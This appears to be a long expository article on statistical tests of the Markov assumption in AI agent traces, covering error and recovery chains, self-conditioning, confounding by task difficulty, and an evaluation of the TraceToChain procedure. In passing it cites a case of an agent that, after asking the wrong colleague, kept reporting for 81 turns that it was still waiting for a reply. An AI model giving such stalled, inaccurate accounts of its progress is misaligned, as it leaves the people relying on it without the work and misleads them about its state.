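# Testing the Markov assumption in agent traces: do past errors make new errors more likely?

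## The Markov assumption in a model of agent errors and recoveries

A Markov chain models something that moves among a set of states one step at a time, where the chance of each move depends only on the present state. Engineers have used Markov chains to estimate how long machines and programs run before they fail. Researchers now apply them to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by calling a tool (such as a search engine, code editor or command line), reading the result and choosing the next action. Agents make mistakes along the way and repair some of them. Once researchers have estimated the chance of a mistake and the chance of a repair, they can use a Markov chain to make forecasts for runs of any length.

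The forecast assumes that only the present state affects what happens next. There is reason to doubt this for language models in particular, because a model takes its own earlier output, including its mistakes, as input each time it produces the next step.

The data for checking the Markov assumption are agent traces, step-by-step records of each run's model outputs, tool calls, results and final outcome. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents err and recover, models the agent as drawing its next action from a distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$, where $g$ is the task goal and $\tau_{\le t}$ is the whole trace up to step $t$. The next action can therefore depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas a Markov model of errors replaces that history with one label.

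### Two states and two probabilities

The simplest such model has two labels, "on track" and "in error". A coding agent that edits the wrong file is in error; when it reverts the edit, it is back on track. Let $a$ be the chance that an on-track agent is in error at the next step, and $r$ the chance that an agent in error is back on track at the next step. The table of transition probabilities, with "on track" in the first row and column, is

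$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1-a & a\\ r & 1-r\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the illustrative values $a = 0.05$ and $r = 0.40$, an on-track stretch lasts $1/a = 20$ steps on average and an error spell lasts $1/r = 2.5$ steps. A full cycle therefore averages 22.5 steps, 2.5 of them in error, so in the long run the agent spends $a/(a+r) = 11.1\%$ of its steps in error.

Two features of this chain are easy to misread in a log. First, if every run starts on track, the share of runs in error rises from 5% after one step to 7.8% after two, 10.6% after five and 11.1% from about the tenth step on, even though $a$ and $r$ stay constant. Second, a step in error is followed by another step in error 60% of the time, compared with 5% for an on-track step. Past errors therefore predict later errors even in this simple Markov chain, because an error often lasts more than one step. To test whether past errors make *new* errors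 more likely, we need to compare agents that are on track after recovering from an error with on-track agents that have not erred.

Many models leave out recovery. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) begins with a baseline in which each step succeeds independently with the same probability $p$ and any error ends the task, so the probability of success after $t$ steps is $p^t$. The paper uses this baseline for intuition, then shows that real step accuracy is not constant. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that at $p = 0.99$ the probability of a clean run drops below one half at 69 steps. It also gives an example that adds a third state, irreversible failure, to a chain with recovery. The chance of contamination is 3% per step, and the chance that contamination turns into failure is 5%. About a tenth of runs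 survive 100 steps with no recovery, compared with about six tenths when the recovery chance is 25%. Survival therefore depends heavily on the recovery probability $r$, and on whether $r$ is really a single number.

### What the model assumes

Write $X_t$ for the label at step $t$. The Markov property is the statement that

$$\Pr(X_{t+1}=j \mid X_t=i,\,X_{t-1},\dots,X_0)=\Pr(X_{t+1}=j \mid X_t=i).$$

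In words: given the present label, the earlier labels do not change the chances of what comes next. Time homogeneity is a separate statement, that these chances are the same at every step of the run:

$$\Pr(X_{t+1}=j \mid X_t=i)=p_{ij}\quad\text{for every } t.$$

The Markov property and homogeneity can each hold without the other. Suppose $a$ is 0.05 for the first 50 steps and 0.10 afterwards, regardless of what has happened in the run. Then homogeneity fails but the Markov property holds, because the earlier history doesn't help predict the next label once the current label and step number are known.

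Suppose instead that an agent that recovered at the latest step errs with probability 0.15, while an agent that has been on track for longer errs with probability 0.045. This rule is the same at step 10 and at step 500, and the one-step probabilities are also the same once the effect of the starting state has worn off. But the Markov property fails, because the label "on track" does not show whether the agent has just recovered. The chain has order two, which means that a forecast needs the latest two labels. This failure may not show up in summary statistics. With $r$ still at 0.40, an analyst who pools all the steps would estimate $a$ at 0.05 and the long-run share of steps in error at 11.2%, practically the same as in the original chain.

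A constant $r$ has a further consequence, for the length of error spells. The hazard of an event is the chance that it happens at a given step if it has not happened before that step. In the two-state model the hazard of recovery is $r$ at the first step of an error spell, at the second, and at every later one. The length $L$ of a spell then follows a geometric distribution,

$$\Pr(L=k)=(1-r)^{k-1}r.$$

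At $r = 0.40$, 40% of spells last one step, 24% last two, and about 0.6% last more than ten. An agent that has been stuck for ten steps will stay stuck for another 2.5 steps on average, the same as at the start of the spell.

Real traces seem to conflict with that last implication. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague for the location of a code repository. It asked the wrong person and then reported, for the remaining 81 turns of the run, that it was still waiting for a reply. With $r = 0.40$, a spell of at least 81 steps has a probability of about $2\times10^{-18}$. One such run does not refute the Markov property, because a smaller $r$ could explain it. At $r = 0.01$, nearly half of all spells last 81 steps or more, but hardly any end within two steps, so no single value of $r$ fits a log with many quick repairs and a few very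 long spells.

### The whole context and the coarse label

A language model is a Markov chain if its state is defined as the entire text in its context window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any model that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a context window of limited size. Each new token turns one text into another, and the model's fixed weights determine the probability of each change. When the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The paper's toy model, with two possible tokens and a window of three, has 14 states. For GPT-3, the paper estimates about $10^{9632}$ possible transitions.

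For an agent, the state must also include the environment: the files on disk, the open web pages, and the messages other people have sent. Nothing outside the state can then influence the next step, so the Markov property holds by construction and no data could count against it. A state defined this way is also useless for forecasting, because long contexts almost never repeat and we can't estimate transition probabilities from a state that appears only once.

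A test can examine whether a coarse label is enough to predict the next state. When an analyst groups thousands of different contexts under "on track", the Markov property generally holds only if all of them lead to an error with the same probability. For example, two coding agents might both be on track, one after 3,000 tokens of clean work and the other after 90,000 tokens that include six failed edits and the agent's apologies for them. The two-state model assigns both the same 5% chance of an error.

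Researchers who fit these chains acknowledge that they simplify the agent's behavior. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) sorts the steps of a trace into clusters such as "plan" or "tool result" and counts the moves between them. The fitted chain is meant to be a compact summary, not to recover every hidden state of the agent or its environment. The procedure also checks how many earlier steps the next step depends on and whether the transition probabilities stay constant. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models written-out reasoning as a Markov chain with a bound on the chance of error at each step (3% in a worked example of 12 steps), and calls this "a modelling choice whose adequacy is an empirical question".

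An analyst may be able to fix a label that fails the test by splitting it. For example, if past errors turn out to matter, the analyst can split "on track" into "on track, no errors yet" and "on track after an error", and the finer labels may pass. But the analyst first has to find out which part of the history the old label left out.

### Four departures that look alike in a log

The table gives four candidates, each with an example of how it might appear in a run.

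| What the chance of a move seems to depend on | Example |
|---|---|
| Past errors | Having guessed one function name wrongly, the agent keeps guessing names instead of looking them up. |
| Context length or step number | At step 200 the agent breaks a formatting rule that it had followed without a slip until then. |
| Time already spent in an error | After nine runs of the same failing command, the agent is less likely to change course than it was after one. |
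| Task heterogeneity | Runs on a badly documented code base collect errors early and late, because every step there is hard. |

Sinha and colleagues gave the name self-conditioning to the increase in a model's chance of error caused by seeing its own earlier errors in its context, which they found in an experiment on running sums. One plausible mechanism is that training rewards the model for producing likely continuations, and the likely continuation of a transcript full of mistakes is another mistake. Past errors can also do harm through changes to the environment. The agent in the simulated software company had renamed an account, and deleting text from the agent's context doesn't undo that. Past errors can also make new ones less likely. An agent that has seen an import fail may avoid it from then on, in which case past errors lower $a$, which also violates the Markov property.

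A context-length effect is a change in accuracy caused by the amount of text in the context, whether or not that text contains errors. It can break the Markov property because one agent may print a whole log file where another prints three lines, so their contexts differ at the same step in a way that neither the label nor the step number records. If context grew by the same amount at each step in every run, length would depend only on the step number, and the effect would break time homogeneity but the Markov property would still hold. Long contexts also tend to contain more errors because there has been more time to make them, so in an ordinary log the effects of length and past errors rise together.

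The time an agent has already spent in an error matters more for $r$ than for $a$. The chance of recovery, $r$, might fall as the agent repeats itself, or rise if the surrounding software forces a new plan after five failures. Semi-Markov models let the chance of leaving a state vary with the time spent in it.

Task heterogeneity, meaning differences in difficulty among tasks that the state labels do not record, can imitate all three of the other effects. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with $a = 0.01$, and half are hard, with $a = 0.09$. Within each task $a$ is constant, so the past has no influence. Across all runs, the chance of an error at the first on-track step is 5%. Of the runs that err at that step, 90% are on hard tasks, so once they have recovered, their chance of an error at the next on-track step is 8.2%. Of the runs that do not err, slightly under half are on hard tasks,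 and their chance is 4.8%. An analyst who pools the runs would therefore find the risk of an error 70% higher after an earlier error than after a step without one.

The same arithmetic makes agents seem to get stuck, even though errors on a given task never become harder to fix. If half of all error spells occur on tasks with $r = 0.70$ and half on tasks with $r = 0.10$, the hazard of recovery is 40% at the first step of a spell. Among spells that outlast five steps, it is about 10%, because nearly all the spells on tasks with $r = 0.70$ have ended.

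Economists worked through this problem decades ago with employment records. People who have been unemployed once are more likely to be unemployed again, either because unemployment changes something about them or because the people who lose jobs differed from the start. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first case "true state dependence" and the second "spurious". He illustrates the difference with urns, where drawing a red ball stands for the event. If people have urns with different mixtures and replace each ball they draw, a person's past draws predict the later ones but don't affect them. If the urns are identical and red balls are added after every red draw, each red draw makes another more likely. In a further variant, the added balls are removed as soon as the person draws a black one. This is a reasonable model of an error that grows harder to leave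 while it lasts and has no effect once it is over.

Heckman also describes an urn in which somebody swaps part of the contents at random after each draw, regardless of the colour drawn. Recent draws then predict the next one better than remote draws do, although no draw affects any other. A task with hard and easy stretches behaves the same way, so differences in difficulty *within* a task can look like a short memory. Comparing runs on the same task does not automatically remove these differences.

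Heckman and Borjas (1980), in *Does Unemployment Cause Future Unemployment?*, distinguish occurrence dependence (on the number of earlier spells of unemployment), duration dependence (on the length of the present spell) and lagged duration dependence (on the length of earlier spells). An agent's errors could also show lagged duration dependence, because a mistake that took forty steps to repair leaves more failed work in the context than a typo does.

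### Why the difference matters

The right remedy for the extra errors depends on their cause. If self-conditioning causes them, deleting old failed attempts from the agent's context lowers $a$. If context length causes them, the deletion helps only by shortening the text, and cutting an equal amount of correct work that the agent no longer needs would help as much. If agents become less likely to recover the longer an error lasts, the obvious remedy is to interrupt them after a few failed steps. If the whole pattern comes from task heterogeneity, deleting old errors does nothing, because the task is as hard as it was before. An early error is still useful in that case because it marks a task worth giving to a stronger model or a human.

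Heckman's example has the same structure. Some economists held that short-term job programmes lower unemployment permanently because work experience makes people more employable. Others held that the programmes have no lasting effect because people differ in their risk of unemployment. Both explanations fit the same raw correlation, and both can be true. In Heckman's data on married women past their childbearing years, past employment raised the chance of present employment even after he allowed for individual differences, but estimates that did not handle those differences properly made the effect look much larger. Agent data could easily turn out the same way, with past errors having a real effect that is smaller than it first appears.

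### Steps, tokens and minutes

Time homogeneity also depends on how time is measured. Wang and colleagues list loop iterations, tool calls, tokens and wall-clock time among the ways to measure a run's length. These measures can differ widely. The agent that waited for a reply took 98 actions in 22 minutes but made only two changes to anything outside itself. A task's length can also be measured separately, as the time a skilled person would need to complete it.

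An error rate that is constant in one unit, such as tokens, is generally not constant in another, such as steps. If an agent errs at a steady rate of once per 10,000 tokens, its chance of an error per step is 4.9% when steps are 500 tokens long and 18% when they grow to 2,000 tokens. An analyst who counts steps would find that the agent deteriorates, even though its hazard per token is constant. Human minutes, the time a person would need for the same work, can diverge from both counts, since an agent may do an hour of a person's work in one step and then need forty steps for a five-minute chore.

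Another problem with the step count is that errors increase it. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. On such a task, only the runs that went wrong reach step 80, so comparing step 80 with step 20 compares the bad runs with all runs. Human minutes do not have this problem, because the task determines them before the run begins.

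## Testing memory and constancy in step-by-step sequences

To test the Markov property, an analyst labels every step in a set of agent traces and counts how often each label follows each other label. Anderson and Goodman (1957), in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, worked out the standard tests for such counts. The tests grew out of survey research. In an example from Anderson's *Panels and Time Series Analysis* (1976), interviewers asked voters in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to October 1940 which party they intended to vote for. Each voter's six answers form a short sequence of labels ("Republican", "Democrat", "don't know"), like the labeled steps of an agent run.

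If the chain has order one and constant probabilities, the best estimate of a transition probability is a simple share. Of all the steps with label $i$ that have a successor, it is the fraction that label $j$ follows:

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}.$$

Every test in this family compares such a pooled share with shares computed from parts of the data. The analyst groups steps by what came before them to test the order of the chain, and by their place in the run to test homogeneity.

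### First order against second order

Let $n_{ijk}$ be the number of times the labels $i$, $j$ and $k$ occur on three consecutive steps, and let $n_{ij+}$ be the sum of these counts over $k$. A second-order chain uses the estimate $\hat p_{ijk}=n_{ijk}/n_{ij+}$, which depends on the previous label $i$ as well as the present label $j$. A first-order chain pools over the previous label and uses $\hat p_{jk}=\sum_i n_{ijk}/\sum_i n_{ij+}$. Two statistics measure how far apart these estimates are, the likelihood-ratio statistic

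$$G^2=2\sum_{i,j,k} n_{ijk}\,\ln\frac{\hat p_{ijk}}{\hat p_{jk}}$$

and Pearson's chi-square statistic

$$X^2=\sum_{i,j,k} n_{ij+}\,\frac{(\hat p_{ijk}-\hat p_{jk})^2}{\hat p_{jk}}.$$

If the chain has order one and the sample is large, both test statistics follow a chi-square distribution with $m(m-1)^2$ degrees of freedom, where $m$ is the number of labels. This is how many more free probabilities a second-order chain has than a first-order chain.

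The comparison with a chi-square distribution is needed because a chain of higher order always fits the data at least as well. *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* (2014), a study of how people click through websites, shows this with artificial data. The researchers drew every click at random from 26 possible states, so the data had no memory, yet the likelihood (the probability of the data under the fitted model) still rose with each increase in order. They criticise an earlier study by Chierichetti and colleagues, which had concluded from higher likelihoods that web users are not Markovian. For a test of order $k$ against any higher order $r$, the chi-square distribution has $(m^r-m^k)(m-1)$ degrees of freedom.

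With the two labels "on track" and "in error", the test has two degrees of freedom, one for each label. The first uses the on-track steps to test whether a new error is more likely when the agent has just recovered. The second uses the in-error steps to test whether recovery is less likely when the error is more than one step old. An analyst who reports only the total cannot tell an agent that makes more new errors from one that gets stuck in old ones.

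### A worked table

In this invented example, an analyst labels 1,200 on-track steps by hand. Because recoveries are rare, she chooses 1,000 steps where the agent was also on track one step earlier and 200 where it had just recovered, rather than sampling at random. She then records what happened at the next step.

| Previous step | Next step in error | Next step on track | Total | Share in error |
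|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| In error | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10.0% |
| Both | 70 | 1,130 | 1,200 | 5.8% |

If the previous step made no difference, we would expect about 58.3 errors among the 1,000 steps and 11.7 among the 200. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

$$G^2=2\left(50\ln\tfrac{50}{58.3}+950\ln\tfrac{950}{941.7}+20\ln\tfrac{20}{11.7}+180\ln\tfrac{180}{188.3}\right)\approx 6.59.$$

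The table covers only on-track steps, so there is one degree of freedom and the p-value is about 0.01. Pearson's statistic is 7.59, with a p-value of 0.006. Both tests reject the Markov property at the usual 5% level. An agent that has just recovered seems twice as likely to err as one that has been on track for longer.

### Choosing the order with AIC and BIC

A significance test compares two orders at a time. Analysts who want to rank several orders usually give each one a score that rewards fit and penalises parameters. With $L$ for the maximised likelihood, $d$ for the number of free probabilities and $n$ for the number of observed transitions, the two common scores are Akaike's information criterion and the Bayesian information criterion:

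$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\ln L+2d,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=-2\ln L+d\ln n.$$

The preferred order is the one with the lowest score on Akaike's information criterion (AIC). A chain of order $k$ with $m$ states has $d=m^k(m-1)$ free parameters. Tong, in *Determination of the order of a Markov chain by Akaike's information criterion*, developed a procedure for choosing the order based on AIC and tried it on weather records, among other data.

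In the worked table, the model with memory estimates one more probability than the model without it. AIC selects the model with memory if $G^2$ exceeds 2, and BIC selects it if $G^2$ exceeds $\ln 1200=7.09$, where 1,200 is the number of steps. Since $G^2$ is 6.59, AIC selects the model with memory, while BIC narrowly selects the model without it.

The two criteria disagree because each acts as a significance test with its own threshold. When there is no memory, $G^2$ on one degree of freedom exceeds 2 in about 16% of samples, so AIC gives a false alarm about one time in six. *Markov Chain Order Estimation and χ2-divergence measure* (2009) recounts Katz's proof that AIC keeps a positive chance of choosing too high an order however large the sample gets. BIC's threshold at 1,200 steps corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%, and the rate falls as the sample grows, but BIC can miss real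 memory in small samples. If the analyst doubled her sample and found the same percentages, $G^2$ would double to 13.2 while the threshold rose only to 7.8, and BIC would then also select the model with memory.

For a log with few labels, an AIC difference in favour of memory is weak evidence unless it is large. Here the difference is 4.6 points. But a larger difference would not solve the main problem, because both criteria measure only whether the previous step *predicts* the next one.

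### The same counts, split by difficulty

Suppose the analyst now looks up which task each step came from and sorts the tasks into easy and hard.

| Tasks | Previous step | Steps | Errors at next step | Share in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | On track | 875 | 35 | 4% |
| Easy | In error | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Hard | On track | 125 | 15 | 12% |
| Hard | In error | 150 | 18 | 12% |

A recent recovery makes no difference within the easy tasks or within the hard tasks, and $G^2$ is zero in both. The pooled table showed a doubling because 75% of the recoveries came from hard tasks, compared with 12.5% of the other steps. Comparing easy with hard tasks while ignoring the previous step gives $G^2=21.2$ on one degree of freedom, far more than the 6.59 for the previous step.

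The analyst's sampling exaggerated the false memory because she looked for recoveries in runs on hard tasks, where they were easiest to find. In a complete log of long runs, the number of recoveries nearly equals the number of errors. The same mix of tasks with 4% and 12% error rates would then give an error rate of about 6.5% after a recovery and 5% otherwise. Mixing the tasks would still create false memory, but less of it.

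This is Heckman's spurious state dependence. He shows algebraically how it arises when an analyst pools different people. Let $d(i,t)$ be 1 if person $i$ experiences the event in period $t$ and 0 if not, and write

$$d(i,t)=\varphi_i+\delta\sum_{t'<t}d(i,t')+U(i,t).$$

Here $\varphi_i$ is the person's own tendency, $\delta$ is the effect of each past event and $U$ is chance variation. If the analyst uses one average for everybody instead of a separate $\varphi_i$, the differences between people go into the error term. People with a high $\varphi_i$ also have more past events, so the estimate of $\delta$ is too high even when the true $\delta$ is zero. For agents, the task takes the place of the person. A regression of this kind that adjusts for each task is the natural next step beyond tables of counts.

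Before Heckman's paper, researchers studying accident proneness had tried to use the number of accidents per person to tell whether one accident makes another more likely or whether some people are simply more prone to them. Heckman credits Bates and Neyman (1951) with showing that these totals cannot distinguish the two explanations, and that doing so requires each person's history over time. Similarly, if a benchmark publishes only the number of errors per run, its readers need the traces to tell whether one error makes another more likely.

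Splitting by difficulty removes the evidence for memory but does not show that there is none, because the data are too limited. The split table contains only 50 recoveries on easy tasks, and two errors out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. Even with both kinds of task combined, the data would be compatible with a rise of four percentage points after a recovery.

The difficulty rating must also come from outside the runs under test. If the analyst rates a task as hard because the agent made many errors on it, she is sorting the runs by the same errors whose effect she wants to measure, and the split may hide a real effect. Ratings based on human completion times or a different set of runs avoid this problem. But with only two categories, tasks rated "hard" will still differ in difficulty.

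### Comparing each run with its own rearrangements

An analyst without difficulty ratings can use the method in *Exact test for Markov order* (Pethel and Hahs, 2013). The analyst generates artificial sequences with exactly the same transition counts, first label and last label as the observed sequence. If the chain has order one, all such sequences are equally likely, whatever the transition probabilities. The analyst then computes a second-order statistic for the observed sequence and checks whether it is extreme compared with the values for the artificial ones. The paper gives the example of twelve observations, 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1, for which 80 such sequences exist.

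Pethel and Hahs designed the method for short sequences, but it can also prevent constant differences between tasks from being mistaken for memory in agent traces. To do this, the analyst rearranges each run separately, so that every artificial run keeps the error and recovery counts of its original. Each run, including one on a hard task, is then compared only with rearrangements of itself. Because only the order differs, the comparison tests whether errors follow closely on recoveries within a run more often than expected by chance.

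Much of the data contributes nothing to this comparison. A run with a single error spell is uninformative because no rearrangement of it can put a new error right after a recovery. Hard stretches within a run can also still create the false appearance of memory, because errors cluster there.

The method also deals with sparse counts, which are common in agent logs because errors are rare. The standard test relies on the chi-square distribution, which is only an approximation for large samples. Pethel and Hahs simulated chains with four labels and tested the true order at the 5% level. With 400 observations from a first-order chain, the standard test wrongly rejected the true order in 9% of trials. For a fourth-order chain, it did so in 74% of trials, and in 77% with 800 observations. The exact test's rejection rate was at or close to 5% in all these cases. An analyst who keeps raising the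 order with standard tests may therefore conclude that a log has longer memory than it does.

### Early steps against late steps

To test time homogeneity, the analyst cuts the runs into segments, for example steps 1 to 50 and all later steps, and estimates a separate table of transition probabilities for each. With $s$ segments, $\hat p^{(h)}_{ij}$ for the estimate in segment $h$, $n^{(h)}_i$ for the number of transitions out of label $i$ there, and $\hat p_{ij}$ for the pooled estimate, the statistic that Anderson gives for comparing several chains is

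$$X^2=\sum_{h=1}^{s}\sum_{i,j} n^{(h)}_i\,\frac{\left(\hat p^{(h)}_{ij}-\hat p_{ij}\right)^2}{\hat p_{ij}},$$

with $(s-1)m(m-1)$ degrees of freedom. For two labels and two segments that is 2. At the other extreme, the analyst can treat each step as its own segment. For runs of $T$ steps the degrees of freedom are then $m(m-1)(T-2)$, or 196 for two labels and 100 steps. The finer test can detect any pattern of change in principle, but it spreads the evidence over so many comparisons that it is poor at detecting a slow drift. It also needs many runs, since each step must supply enough transitions for a table of its own.

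*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 runs with eight language models. In each run, the agent had up to 20 chances to take a small reward, which ended the run, or keep waiting for a larger one. There were enough runs to fit a regression for the hazard of giving in with a separate baseline for each step. The initial rate of giving in was 6.2%. Had it stayed there for all 20 steps, about 72% of the runs would have ended early, but only 17.6% did, so the hazard in the pooled data was not constant. Some of the eight models tended to give in right at the start, and their early exits left a more patient group behind, so this result does not show that waiting made any agent more patient.

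Agent runs of unequal length have the opposite problem, because hard tasks last longer. For example, 1,000 early on-track steps might include 750 on easy tasks with a 4% error rate and 250 on hard tasks with a 12% rate, giving 60 errors, or 6%. If all the easy tasks finish by step 50, 250 later on-track steps would all come from hard tasks and give 30 errors, or 12%. The likelihood-ratio statistic for the on-track row is then 9.56 on one degree of freedom (p ≈ 0.002), so the test rejects homogeneity even though every task has a constant error rate.

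Comparing early with late steps only in long runs can still mislead. Errors lengthen runs, so long runs contain more early errors than typical runs of the same task, which can hide a real increase in errors later. It is better to compare early with late steps separately for easy and hard tasks, if the runs on each task have similar lengths.

The tests of order and homogeneity also interfere with each other, because the order test assumes constant probabilities. Suppose the chance of an error is 5% in the first half of the on-track steps and 10% in the second, regardless of the agent's history. Recoveries are then also more common in the second half, so in the pooled data the error rate is 8.3% just after a recovery and 7.4% otherwise. With a large enough sample, the order test will reject first order. An analyst can avoid this by testing the order within each segment.

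Both assumptions have failed in other fields where people relied on them. Jonsson (2011), in *Tests of Markov Order and Homogeneity in a Markov Chain*, recommends testing order 0 against order 1, then order 1 against order 2, and so on until a test no longer rejects the lower order. In his data on patients returning to work from sick leave, wrong assumptions about order or homogeneity could seriously distort forecasts of the patients' health. Economists who study whether poor regions catch up with rich ones have mostly assumed a constant first-order chain. Bickenbach and Bode, in *Evaluating the Markov Property in Studies of Economic Convergence*, tested this assumption on income per head in 48 US states and clearly rejected it.

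### Why a one-step-back test can miss a growing effect

The second-order test compares agents that have just recovered with agents that were already on track. It works well if a mistake has a strong effect that fades quickly. But with self-conditioning, each mistake in the context may slightly raise the risk of another for the rest of the run.

Suppose an on-track agent starts with a 3% chance of an error per step, and each error permanently adds 0.3 percentage points to that chance. After 200 on-track steps, the chance averages 5.5%, nearly double. Yet when we pool those 200 steps, the error rate is about 4.7% just after a recovery and 4.1% otherwise. The two rates are close because agents in both groups have made similar numbers of past errors. For example, an agent at step 150 that has been on track for ten steps has made almost as many errors as one that has just recovered.

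With 50 such runs, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference about 8% of the time, barely more often than it would reject if there were no effect. On the same data, we would expect about 175 errors in the first 100 on-track steps of the 50 runs and 236 in the second 100, and a test of early against late steps would detect that difference about 85% of the time. Past errors cause the whole increase in this example, but an analyst who ran both tests would probably conclude that history doesn't matter and that agents get worse as runs get longer.

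Raising the order of the chain is impractical. A chain of order ten with two labels has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ histories, most of which never occur in a log, and even ten steps may be too few to contain more than one error. A more practical test replaces the previous label with the number of errors so far, then compares steps with no earlier errors, steps with one or two, and steps with more. Differences between tasks distort this comparison even more than the one-step-back test, because runs with many errors are mostly on hard tasks. The number of errors also rises with the length of the context. The comparison therefore needs adjustments for task and length, which a regression can provide.

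Using many labels weakens the test in another way. With six labels, the comparison of first and second order has 150 degrees of freedom. Without memory, $G^2$ then averages about 150, and the 5% threshold is about 180. If past errors affect only one kind of move and raise $G^2$ by 20, the test will usually miss the effect. AIC, which was too lenient with one extra probability, is even stricter here because it requires $G^2$ to exceed 300. An analyst who suspects a particular kind of memory should test only the row of the table where it would appear, and choose that row before looking at the data.

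### How labels create and hide memory

The results also depend on the labels, because mislabelled steps alone can make a process appear to have memory. The earlier two-state chain, with a 5% chance of an error and a 40% chance of recovery, has order one, so its next state depends only on the present one. Suppose a person or model labelling the steps misses one error step in five, at random, and marks it "on track". Some apparent recoveries are then really continuing errors. In the labelled data, an error follows 14.2% of the on-track steps that come right after an error, about three times the 4.6% rate for other on-track steps.

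Economists met the same difficulty in employment records. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* examines how wrongly recorded employment status affects attempts to separate state dependence from heterogeneity. The problem is at least as serious in agent traces, because there is often no agreed rule for when an error begins or ends. An agent may write a faulty function and continue for thirty steps before a test fails, and a labeller who looks at one step at a time will mark all thirty as on track.

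Coarse labels can also hide real memory. Suppose that after a failed import an agent becomes careful and errs at the next on-track step 1% of the time, while after editing the wrong file it becomes confused and errs 9% of the time. If the two kinds of error are equally common, grouping them under the single label "in error" gives an average rate of 5%. If the usual rate is also 5%, the second-order test detects no memory, even though both kinds of error change the later error rate.

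Conversely, finer labels can make a process with memory satisfy the Markov property. Anderson shows how to rewrite a second-order chain with two states as a first-order chain with four, by making each pair of consecutive labels a state. The new chain is Markov even if past errors strongly affect new ones, because its states include those errors. This helps with forecasting, but finding out whether past mistakes cause new ones requires comparing the transition probabilities from states that differ only in their past.

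### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) combines several of these tests in TraceToChain, a procedure for agent traces. TraceToChain fits a chain with two final states, success and failure, and intermediate states that it identifies automatically.

To find the states, the procedure first turns each step into a list of numbers. These come either from simple facts, such as the type of tool, an error code and whether the step is a retry, or from a language model's numerical representation of the agent's written reasoning. Ward linkage, a clustering method, then merges similar steps into groups, and each group becomes a state. The procedure chooses the number of groups using the silhouette score, which is high when steps lie close to their own group and far from the nearest other group.

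TraceToChain then counts the moves between states and adds one imaginary observation to every possible move, a technique known as Laplace smoothing. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $c_i$ is the number of all moves out of $i$, and $m$ is the number of intermediate states, the estimate is

$$\hat Q_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m+2}.$$

The 2 stands for the final states. Smoothing gives moves that have not yet occurred a nonzero probability. The effect is large for rarely visited states. With five intermediate states, a move that never occurred in 8 visits gets a probability of 6.7%, and one that never occurred in 200 visits gets 0.5%.

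TraceToChain accepts the fitted chain only if it passes two checks. The first-order model must have a lower AIC than the second-order model, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the number of steps that successful runs take must give a p-value above 0.05. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution that the chain predicts and the one in the traces. If the chain fails either check, the paper recommends dividing up the traces, changing the features or using a richer model, and advises against reporting reliability figures from the rejected chain.

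The researchers tested the checks on simulated data, starting with 30 sets of 300 runs from a first-order chain with five states. The procedure accepted all 30. They also generated 15 sets from a second-order chain. AIC rejected all 15, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov check rejected none. A first-order chain can therefore predict very well how long success takes and still be wrong about the steps in between. Many published success curves would look compatible with a Markov chain for the same reason.

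The memory in those 15 sets was very strong. The second-order model's AIC was lower by 1,310 to 1,540 points, compared with 4.6 points in the worked table above. The simulation shows that AIC detects large violations, but it did not include the weak or slowly growing effects that past errors might well produce in agents.

The paper also doesn't directly compare early and late steps. It relies on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov check to detect changes in the rates of success and failure over time, but that check uses only the timing of success in successful runs, and it had just failed to detect strong second-order memory. If the chance of an error and the chance of recovery both rose during a run, their effects on the time to success could largely cancel. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value is also too high whenever the same traces are used to fit and test the chain.

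The paper's main validation avoids reusing traces in this way. It covers seven settings named after agent designs and benchmarks, such as ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. For each setting, the researchers produced 400 runs, fitted the chain to 200 and tested it on the other 200. All seven chains passed, and the lowest Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value was 0.776. The predicted and observed shares of runs that had succeeded by a given step never differed by more than 5.3 percentage points. With 200 test runs, chance can move the observed share by up to about 7 points, so the test would not have revealed smaller errors in the model.

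But the researchers simulated these runs instead of collecting them from ReAct or AutoGPT agents. They used Markov chains whose states imitate the categories of MAST, a collection of failures in multi-agent systems. They added a little random noise to the features of each step and left about 5% of the runs unfinished. The noise was so small that it could hardly ever make one kind of step look like another, so the test included almost none of the labelling errors that create a false appearance of memory. The test shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain from runs that a Markov chain generated. The paper acknowledges that the study does not prove that real agent traces are Markov.

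Differences in task difficulty would probably be the first obstacle on real traces. The paper includes a way to detect them. If all runs came from one chain with success probability $R$, the chance that $k$ independent attempts all succeed would be $R^k$. When attempts at the same task share its difficulty, the chance is higher. With half the tasks at 90% and half at 30%, the average is 60%, and two attempts at the same task both succeed 45% of the time instead of 36%. Such a gap suggests that the log mixes different chains. However, the rule for accepting a chain doesn't include this check, and when AIC rejects first order, the procedure cannot distinguish the effect of past errors from that of mixed difficulty.

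The features used to define states can also record part of the history. A "retry" label implies that an earlier attempt went wrong, and an agent's written reasoning may mention its previous failures. Real traces might then pass the AIC check even though past errors matter, because the states already include information about those errors.

The researchers postponed work on raw runs from SWE-bench, where agents fix real software bugs, and τ-bench, where agents handle conversations with customers. Using these runs would require stable definitions of each step's features, and the public MAST data lack such features.

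## Tests for multi-state models and semi-Markov alternatives

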